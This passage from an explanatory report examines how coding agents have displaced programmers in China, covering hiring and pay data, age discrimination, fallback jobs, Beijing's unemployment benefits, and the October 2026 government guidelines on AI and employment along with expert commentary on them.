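Much of the growth in technology hiring also came from jobs with AI in the description. AI-related jobs made up 26.2% of new-economy openings in January and February 2026, up from 2.3% a year earlier, according to the Maimai figures in Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026). Over the first four months, their number rose 8.7-fold. If they started from the same 2.3%, then for every 100 jobs advertised in early 2025 there were about 123 in early 2026, of which 20 involved AI.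 The other jobs would have risen only 5%, from 98 to 103. Some of the AI jobs were probably existing jobs with an AI requirement added.

Employers paid well for these skills. The median wage for AI-related jobs was 25,340 yuan a month, according to a report by the recruitment site 51job cited in ChinaTechNews' *Artificial Intelligence Job Boom with Rising Salaries and Strict Experience Requirements* (2026). The average office worker in China earned about 7,800 yuan. Maimai's average for new AI jobs was higher, at 60,738 yuan, according to China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles*. 51job's median is probably a better guide for a mid-level programmer, because a few enormous salaries can pull up an average and Maimai's figure covers new-economy companies.

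The pay figures are less encouraging for older programmers, who could not count on years of service bringing much higher pay unless they became managers or recognised experts. In 51job's data, ordinary AI and algorithm specialists earned a little over 28,000 yuan a month, while directors, department heads and industry experts averaged nearly 55,000. Top algorithm jobs for new graduates started at 27,000 yuan, according to Du Qiongfang's *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan* (2026), so the best graduates started on almost as much as an ordinary specialist earned.

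### How long does it take to find work?

There is no reliable average for how long dismissed Chinese programmers take to find a job. The closest available figure measures competition: the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zhaopin found that employers received 59 résumés for each opening in the first ten months of 2025 (Caixin, 2026). The average jobseeker would therefore need to send about 59 résumés to get one job, even if companies filled every opening. Because one applicant can send dozens, the ratio doesn't show how many applicants stayed unemployed.

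AI jobs were not necessarily easier to get. *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge* (Hou, 2025) cites Zhaopin's figure of 68 applicants per AI product manager job, slightly above the general average. Demand for these managers then rose by 81%, but the number of people trying to enter the field may have grown just as fast.

The Wire China describes Deng, a 38-year-old accountant in Beijing who lost his job at a state-owned securities firm after refusing a 30% pay cut. At first he was glad of the time off and the severance, but a year later he had been to 27 interviews without finding a job. His case shows that a search can last a year, but it is little evidence of how long laid-off programmers usually search. He is not a programmer, and he writes about his search online, which people who find work quickly have less reason to do.

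### The age barrier at 35

Chinese employers dismiss people more readily and hire them less from about age 35, which workers call the "curse of 35". An acquaintance told Deng that he might be too old for Chinese firms. In 2022, Tencent signalled to its staff that they were too old on average, which suggests that technology firms also preferred younger workers, and did so before coding agents existed.

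Companies have some practical reasons to prefer younger programmers. Older programmers usually cost more, and managers may expect them to work fewer late evenings or learn new tools more slowly. That last concern may matter more now that employers want people who can use AI. Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has warned that AI will hit young and older workers especially hard, because it devalues the entry-level skills of the young and widens the digital divide for older workers.

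The AI hiring boom favours the young, most obviously through campus recruitment, which is closed to a 40-year-old. Nearly 30% of the companies in a 51job survey were looking for AI talent on campuses, and over half of those wanted more people than the year before. At Alibaba and its shopping business Taobao and Tmall, AI-related jobs made up 80% of campus openings.

Experience requirements may have a similar effect. In 51job's report, 60% of AI jobs required five to ten years' experience in a particular industry, and more than 40% required at least a master's degree. Someone who starts work at 22 with a bachelor's degree has that much experience between the ages of 27 and 32. For someone who starts at 25 with a master's degree, the range is 30 to 35. A 40-year-old who started at either age would have 15 to 18 years' experience. Employers can still hire older applicants, and may value their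 knowledge of a field such as banking or health care, but most of the people they have in mind are younger.

All this suggests that employers prefer younger programmers, but how strongly is uncertain, because no good statistics compare how often technology companies reject programmers above and below 35 with similar skills. Employers who ask for five to ten years' experience are also not looking only for graduates. For Fei, who is five years past the supposed limit and more than 20 from retirement, the barrier probably means a longer search and lower pay, and makes specialised knowledge more important. AP does not report what kind of software he wrote, so it is unclear whether he has any.

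### Ways to earn a living

Another programming job is the most direct way out, and the Boss Zhipin figures suggest there were plenty. But Caixin reported in 2024 that there were already too many programmers because internet companies were outsourcing their simpler development work. Some other employees could also now do part of a programmer's job. An intern on an AI video project told Sangdan and Tang that the company expected its product managers, who decide what a product should do, to learn AI coding tools and contribute code.

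Workers who find a new job may have to accept lower pay. Wu Qiong, the data analyst who automated her own reports, took a job at a traditional manufacturing company for 30% less. (Caixin changed the names of the workers in that article.) Her old employer, a web-development firm, had moved into AI without making a profit and dismissed more than 60% of its staff, so automation was only part of the reason she lost her job. Li Meng, a 35-year-old visual designer, found employers combining design, video editing, social media and AI image generation in one job and offering between 5,000 and 8,000 yuan a month, compared with about 10,000 before.

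Programmers already have some of the skills needed for AI-related work. China Daily's *AI acumen a must-have for tech jobs* (2026) reports that by September 2026 companies were moving their AI hiring from model research towards building applications. Someone who has spent years connecting databases and websites is better prepared to build applications than to design a new model. Application development engineers made up 53.9% of AI openings in 51job's graduate survey, though those jobs were for beginners.

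But moving into AI work does not guarantee job security. Xia Xue had switched to AI video editing when her employer, a micro-drama company in Beijing, replaced live-action series with AI-generated ones. The company dismissed her anyway, because AI had made the work easy enough for it to hire less experienced people for lower pay. Programmers could face the same problem if their main new skill is operating an AI agent, since agents keep getting easier to use.

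Freelancers have more freedom but face falling prices. Qin, the programmer in Shandong who corrects his clients' AI-written drafts, now earns about half his old rate per project. To keep his old income, he would have to finish twice as many projects, which would require finding enough clients and saving enough time with AI. The illustrator Zhu Zijian worked faster with AI but earned less overall because clients asked for shorter deadlines and lower fees.

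Some clients no longer need a freelancer. Yajun Zhang, who set up a consultancy in Hong Kong in March 2026, asked a Malaysian company to build a website. The company quoted $6,000 and three weeks. Zhang, who has no background in computer science, instead subscribed to an AI coding service for $50 and built the site in three days. A large company's payment system would be harder to build this way, but small websites are the kind of work a newly laid-off programmer might hope to live on.

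### Interest in AI businesses, and the income from them

Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, told Chan and Fu that people who fear replacement and people who have quit ordinary jobs are both "often eager to experiment" with businesses built on AI. Zhang's consultancy is one such business. She uses AI agents to write material, run social media accounts and monitor the news, work that would otherwise need a team of five. "For me, this is a golden era," she told The Wire China.

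The Wire China doesn't report earnings for Zhang's consultancy, which was only a few months old. She had also worked for the World Economic Forum and the advisory firm Brunswick, so she probably started with better contacts than most programmers have. Jack Linzhou Xing, who researches Chinese society at Harvard, regards determined adopters like her as exceptions.

*The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), a feature reposted by ChinaTechNews, gives a less comfortable picture. In May its author attended a gathering near Hangzhou where about ten people in their twenties were learning to build websites and apps with AI. They called themselves engineers, designers, influencers or "one-person companies", a fashionable term for businesses that use AI in place of employees. A friend of the author described the group as overeducated, downwardly mobile and barely able to pay the rent, even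 though many such people choose cheap towns. That is one person's impression, but it fits Fei's experience of making videos without earning a living from them.

He's own analysis helps explain why. She told AP that almost anyone with AI tools can now do tasks in software and media that once required special training. That makes it cheap to start a business, but thousands of others can offer the same thing, and customers can do some of the work themselves. Her remark about workers' eagerness therefore plausibly describes their interest, but it isn't evidence that AI businesses can replace a programmer's wages.

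Many dismissed workers turn to delivery and driving, which have the lowest barriers to entry, while they look for something better. China had 280 million gig workers by mid-2026, according to The Wire China, and many lack basic benefits and social insurance. Between interviews, Deng delivers food in Beijing on a motorcycle for two platforms. On a good day he makes 160 yuan from about 18 orders, and he can be penalized for late deliveries. He would need 16 good days to earn the city's monthly minimum wage.

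Ride-hailing can bring in more, but the hours are very long. Da, who drives for the ride-hailing company Didi in Shenzhen, works 14 hours a day to support a family of four. Some days he takes home as little as 500 yuan, about 36 yuan an hour. He used to be a property agent and then a shopkeeper, so neither his case nor Deng's shows how many programmers end up in such work, but their earnings give an idea of what a programmer could fall back on. At 500 yuan a day, Da would make 13,000 yuan in a month of 26 working days, less than half the 30,000 yuan a month that the invented programmer in the severance example earns.

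### What unemployment insurance pays in Beijing

A dismissed employee in Beijing can usually claim unemployment benefit, but it replaces only a small part of a programmer's wages. Under Beijing's unemployment insurance rules, the worker and the employer must have paid contributions for at least a year, and the worker must not have left by choice. The worker must also be looking for a job and register as unemployed within 60 days of the contract ending.

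Signing a termination agreement does not necessarily count as leaving by choice. In 2024 Beijing's labour bureau published draft rules that treat a job loss as involuntary if the employer proposed the agreement. Under rules like these, someone who resigns, as Wang did from his scriptwriting job, would normally not qualify for unemployment benefits. Fei presumably met the requirement to have lost his job involuntarily, but someone on a career break who is not looking for work does not meet the requirement to seek a job. AP does not report whether Fei claimed benefits.

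The length of the benefit depends on how long the worker has contributed, counting earlier employers as well.

| Years of contributions | Months of benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 to under 2 | 3 |
| 2 to under 3 | 6 |
| 3 to under 4 | 9 |
| 4 to under 5 | 12 |
| 5 or more | An extra month for each full year, up to a total of 24 |

A 40-year-old programmer who had contributed without a break since age 22 and had never claimed before would be entitled to the full 24 months of unemployment benefits. Payments stop early if the claimant finds work or, without good reason, refuses a job offered by the official employment service.

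The city sets the monthly benefit above its basic welfare allowance but below its minimum wage. That minimum has been 2,540 yuan since September 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Raises Its Pension and Minimum Wage Standards* (2025), and Beijing was not on The Beijing News's September 2026 list of places that had raised theirs that year. The benefit was therefore less than 2,540 yuan a month at the time of the layoff. Shenzhen pays 90% of its minimum wage. The same share in Beijing would be 2,286 yuan, less than 8% of a monthly wage of 30,000 yuan.

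China's unemployment fund paid 161.6 billion yuan in basic support in 2025, including health insurance contributions for the unemployed. That was 34.2% more than in 2024, and the fund ran a deficit, according to Caixin's *China's Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026). The increase could reflect more claimants, longer claims or higher benefit rates, and it doesn't show that AI in particular was a cause. The scheme covered 248 million people in the first four months of 2026, according to Caixin's *China's Unemployment Insurance Fund Slips Into Deficit as Jobless Claims Rise* (2026). That is about a third of China's 725 million workers.

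Beijing's rules also allow for self-employment: a claimant who obtains a business licence may receive the remaining benefit as a lump sum. Even with all 24 months remaining, this would be less than 61,000 yuan, or about two months' wages for the programmer on 30,000 yuan a month.

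## What has the Chinese government done about jobs lost to AI?

The Chinese government has told officials to monitor job losses from AI, assess the risk in some projects and help displaced workers find new jobs. Its main document on the subject, a set of guidelines published on 23 October 2026, places no new legal duty on private companies that replace staff with AI. The guidelines would probably not have prevented the Beijing layoff, though they might have brought Fei and his colleagues more help afterwards.

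The government wants companies to adopt AI quickly, because it expects the technology to drive economic growth, but it also wants employment to stay stable. In *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs*, Huang describes employment as politically sensitive for Beijing because of its link to social stability. The two aims conflict whenever a company recovers the cost of its AI tools by paying fewer people. In the earlier example, coding agents left about 27 of 100 programmers surplus unless demand for software grew. The government is counting on such growth in demand, and on new occupations, to provide work for the people AI displaces.

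### AI Plus and its targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the AI Plus adoption programme in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, published on 26 August 2025. The programme covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. It is best known for aiming to raise the use of "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

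These percentages are targets for how widespread certain products should become, not for the share of companies using AI or the share of work that AI will do. Smart terminals include AI-powered phones and computers, internet-connected cars, household devices and wearables, so China could get a long way towards 70% just by people replacing their old phones. The Chinese text uses the same term, 普及率, for both targets, although the English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. The State Council did not specify whether the rate is a share of people, households or businesses.

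The market research firm IDC put the share of industrial enterprises using AI at 47.5% in 2025, up from 9.6% in 2024. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives a lower official figure of more than 30% by the end of 2025, among manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan. The two counts may cover different firms, or differ on what counts as use, such as whether a factory qualifies if only its sales office has tried a chatbot. Both figures concern industry, so they are a poor guide to software companies.

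AI Plus covers employment in one short passage. The State Council wants AI to create jobs and improve existing ones, and wants AI agents used in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It also calls for training in AI skills and for using AI to assess risks to employment. To soften the impact on workers, it would direct resources for innovation towards areas likely to create many jobs.

Another passage, which matters more to programmers, lists service industries where the State Council wants agents widely used. Software is listed first, ahead of finance, law and transport. A Beijing software company that brought in coding agents in the spring of 2026 was doing what national policy had encouraged for at least six months.

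### From a promise in January to guidelines in October

At a press conference on 27 January 2026, China's labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and jobs. Li's *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (2026) reports that it was one of several planned policies to support employment in key industries and among key groups. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* links the promise to AI Plus, a government initiative that had already combined faster technological development with stronger social safeguards.

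The ministry could cite steady national figures at the time. Huanqiu's *聚焦稳就业保权益* (2026) reports that urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in 2025 and that cities added 12.67 million jobs. Totals that large can hide considerable trouble in one occupation, and a layoff of about 160 people would not be visible in them.

On 17 June the State Council released a five-year plan for its "employment-first" strategy. *China to streamline its employment structure* (Zou, 2026) describes the plan as an effort to create more jobs and a fairer job market by 2030. Its nine priorities include stable employment in labour-intensive industries and more jobs in services. On AI, it calls for new AI-related jobs, training and help for people changing careers. It also promotes AI adoption. According to the Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation* (2026), the plan called for advancing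 AI Plus and exploring new ways for people and AI to work together.

The plan's Chinese text sets a minimum aim of avoiding the risk of large-scale unemployment. Many companies could each dismiss 160 programmers without causing unemployment on that scale. Nie Riming, deputy director of the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, told Huang that the measures were comprehensive but that employment was "ultimately a growth issue". Nie worried most about highly educated young people and middle-aged workers with little education. A 40-year-old programmer probably belongs to neither group, so even a government that shared Nie's priorities could easily overlook him.

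The industry ministry's "AI + Software" plan, published on 11 September, concerns Fei's trade more directly. The ministry wants AI coding tools to reach 20,000 larger software companies by 2028. It also wants software development to move from "manual writing" to collaboration between people and machines, according to Legal Daily's *工业和信息化部印发《“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案》* (2026).

The software plan also includes a task on protecting employment. Yicai's *促进软件产业就业友好发展* (2026) acknowledges that the spread of AI coding has put pressure on people in the industry. Lü Weifeng, secretary-general of the China Software Industry Association, said at the launch that companies would get guidance on creating new kinds of jobs while they upgraded, and staff would get support in moving to higher-value work. In Yicai's account, these promises have no number or date, unlike the adoption target.

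Cover News' *人社部：实施适应人工智能发展促就业行动* (2026) reported that the labour ministry announced a campaign on 10 October to promote employment as AI develops. The State Council's General Office dated its guidelines 16 October and published them a week later. That was almost nine months after the ministry's earlier promise, and Fei had been out of work for at least three months.

### What the October guidelines contain

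The 2026 guidelines set out 18 tasks in six areas. Their Chinese title, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见*, roughly means "opinions on adapting to AI and helping to build an employment-friendly model of development".

| Area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Creating jobs | Jobs in new AI industries; hiring by small firms; AI start-ups; new occupations |
| Adopting AI in a job-friendly way | Human–machine work in traditional industries; slowing displacement; assessing employment risk |
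| Skills | Education of AI specialists; AI training for workers |
| Employment services | AI in carrying out employment policy; better online job services; help with changing jobs |
| Rights and social security | Labour rights where people work alongside AI; cover for flexible workers; fairer sharing of income |
| Monitoring and response | Early warning; research; plans for dealing with job losses |

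Four measures would matter most to someone in Fei's position.

The first is to control the pace of adoption. The General Office wants AI to be used first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, it wants officials to be cautious about the range, intensity and speed of AI use, to affect as few workers as possible. The office does not list those industries or set any limits.

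Under the guidelines' "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), a company introducing AI on a large scale would tell affected workers beforehand and help them move to other work. This is the first time the term has appeared in a national policy document, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026). However, the General Office only "encourages" companies to "explore" such a system. The guidelines do not set the length of the period, define large-scale use or mention pay.

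The rule on risk assessment is firmer but narrower. Officials must assess the risk to employment when they review an AI project that could cause heavy job losses in a "market access field". The phrase probably refers to businesses that need official permission to operate, so a proposal for a fleet of driverless taxis might qualify. For AI projects in other fields, the assessment depends on local circumstances.

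A company that buys subscriptions to a coding agent doesn't normally submit a project for official review, so the assessment wouldn't take place. Some commentary has missed that limit. Zhu Yonghua's *无论AI怎么发展，就业都必须“友好”* (2026), published by a news site in Hunan province, presents the assessment as a general check on AI projects likely to cause heavy job losses, which would mean that technical feasibility is no longer enough for a project to go ahead.

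Public employment services are mostly responsible for helping people change jobs. Eligible workers displaced by AI should receive careers advice, training, job recommendations and support for starting a business. Officials should also pay unemployment benefit promptly and in full to those entitled to it. This would help a dismissed programmer, but it doesn't increase the benefit.

### What if the guidelines had applied in June 2026?

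Fei's employer could probably have carried out the layoff the same way under the guidelines. The General Office addressed them to provincial governments and central ministries, and workers cannot sue under an "opinion" of this kind because it is an instruction to officials rather than a statute. The duties it tells officials to press companies on, such as paying wages and allowing rest, already exist in law. State-owned companies might feel more pressure to follow it, but AP does not report who owned Fei's employer.

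The call for caution in labour-intensive industries probably doesn't cover a software office either. The term usually refers to factories and basic services with many low-paid workers, though software could arguably qualify because wages are a large part of the cost of writing it. The government's other plans also encourage software companies to use AI. AI Plus names software as an industry for agents, and the industry ministry wants coding tools in 20,000 software firms. Local officials who told one of those firms to slow down would be working against that target.

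Enforcement is weak for the same reason. The labour departments and the development and reform departments, which handle economic planning, are to coordinate the work at every level of government. The guidelines contain no penalty for a company that gives no notice. A judge might consider them when deciding whether an employer treated a worker reasonably, but would still decide the case under the existing rules on notice and severance.

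The buffer period applies only to a large-scale introduction of AI, so even an employer that wanted to comply might have had nothing to announce. The measure would not have covered the layoffs if Fei's company made them because of falling sales. If managers cut staff because they expected AI to take over the coding "soon", they might have done so before any large-scale introduction began.

Giving notice also carries a legal risk for the employer. A letter warning programmers that AI would take over their work would be good evidence of why they lost their jobs, and Chinese courts have ruled for workers dismissed individually for that reason, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against sending it. Companies were already avoiding any mention of AI in their layoffs, and they have little reason to change under a voluntary notice scheme.

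Cost is another obstacle. For the hypothetical group of 160 programmers in the severance example, each earning 30,000 yuan a month, a three-month buffer period would cost the company 14.4 million yuan in wages, on top of 38.4 million in ordinary severance. The company would get three more months of work, and the programmers could use the time to hand over undocumented knowledge of its code. But if the company had too little for them to do, it would be paying most of those wages for no work.

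Officials would still have had some informal influence. For example, the guidelines make qualifying AI companies eligible for a special loan scheme for firms that keep or add jobs, and a company hoping for such a loan might hesitate before cutting many jobs.

Fei would have benefited most clearly from training and job recommendations after his dismissal. To get them, he might have had to persuade the labour office that AI had displaced him. The guidelines do not explain how a worker should show this when the employer gives another reason, or none.

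### Can China absorb the losses?

Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, fears that AI will disrupt employment and social stability in China. The scholar Xuenan Cao thinks automation may help by offsetting the country's shrinking workforce. If more people retire than start work, AI could do some of the retirees' work without putting anyone out of a job.

How well Cao's argument answers Prasad's depends largely on how quickly AI eliminates jobs. If China's workforce of about 725 million shrank by 0.5% a year, a hypothetical rate, it would lose about 3.6 million people annually. At that pace, the shrinkage would take about two years to offset the loss of one in ten of the roughly 70 million jobs that Citi considers at high risk, and nearly ten years to offset the loss of half. AI could easily eliminate jobs faster than that in an occupation such as programming.

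Many people could also lose out even if total employment holds steady. Shen Wei's *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (2026), a commentary in China Youth Daily, points out that new jobs may appear in other regions and industries, require other skills and arrive too late for the people who need them, so some workers may lose their jobs or income. For example, a programmer in Beijing would probably struggle to fill the vacancy left by a machinist retiring in another province.

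The economist Cai Fang considers AI's effect on employment highly uncertain and wants institutions in place before it arrives, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). He would encourage services in which productivity is low but demand responds strongly to price. Elderly care might be one example. Such services could employ many people, though probably for much less than a programmer earns.

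Wei Qijia, a researcher at the National Information Center, a government institute, would go further than the guidelines. He suggests regulating displacement that is unnecessary and brings no corresponding benefit to society. This might cover an employer that replaced programmers with AI agents, saved money and sold worse software. But someone would have to judge whether the software was worse, and officials are not well placed to do so.

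Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Communist Party's Central Party School, told a forum that the "Engels' pause" was a passing phase of earlier industrial revolutions. The term describes a period in early industrial Britain when output per worker grew but wages hardly rose. It lasted for decades, most of a working life, which gives some grounds for concern about the transition to AI. Wang's remedies include sharing the gains from technology more widely, but the guidelines contain little detail on how to do that.

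Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, is more confident. In Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), he argues that AI's outstanding ability is to replace people, whereas the internet's main value was to connect them. He expects a severe short-term shock to the labor market but thinks China can manage it, partly because the state can guide the pace of AI development. Such control is plausible for driverless taxis, which need permits, but less so for coding agents, which companies can adopt without permission.

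### Measures and criticism since October

The government has not changed its approach since publishing the guidelines. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised closer monitoring of job displacement and a basic social safety net for everyone. According to Yicai's *密切关注人工智能对就业影响* (2026), Wang also said the commission would extend AI Plus, giving priority to work that is dangerous, dirty or exhausting, such as mining and working at heights. Yicai reports no new rule on dismissals and no start date for the buffer period.

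Chinese press commentary has largely supported the measures, and criticism has mainly been about how well they will work. Shen wants officials to track what happens to workers after a company introduces AI, so that individuals do not bear the whole burden of the change. He also argues that training should help people move into jobs close to their old ones instead of sending everyone into algorithm research. For a 40-year-old programmer, moving to a related job is more realistic than competing with new graduates for research posts.

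Zhu doubts that universities can keep up. He cites a ShanghaiTech University study of hundreds of millions of job advertisements, which found a correlation of only 0.23 between a degree subject's popularity with applicants and demand for it four years later, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The study also found that as AI took over basic coding from Java programmers, designing systems and dealing with faults became more valuable. Zhu concludes that general lessons in using AI tools are not enough, and that training should prepare people for work that requires judgement on the spot and responsibility for the result.
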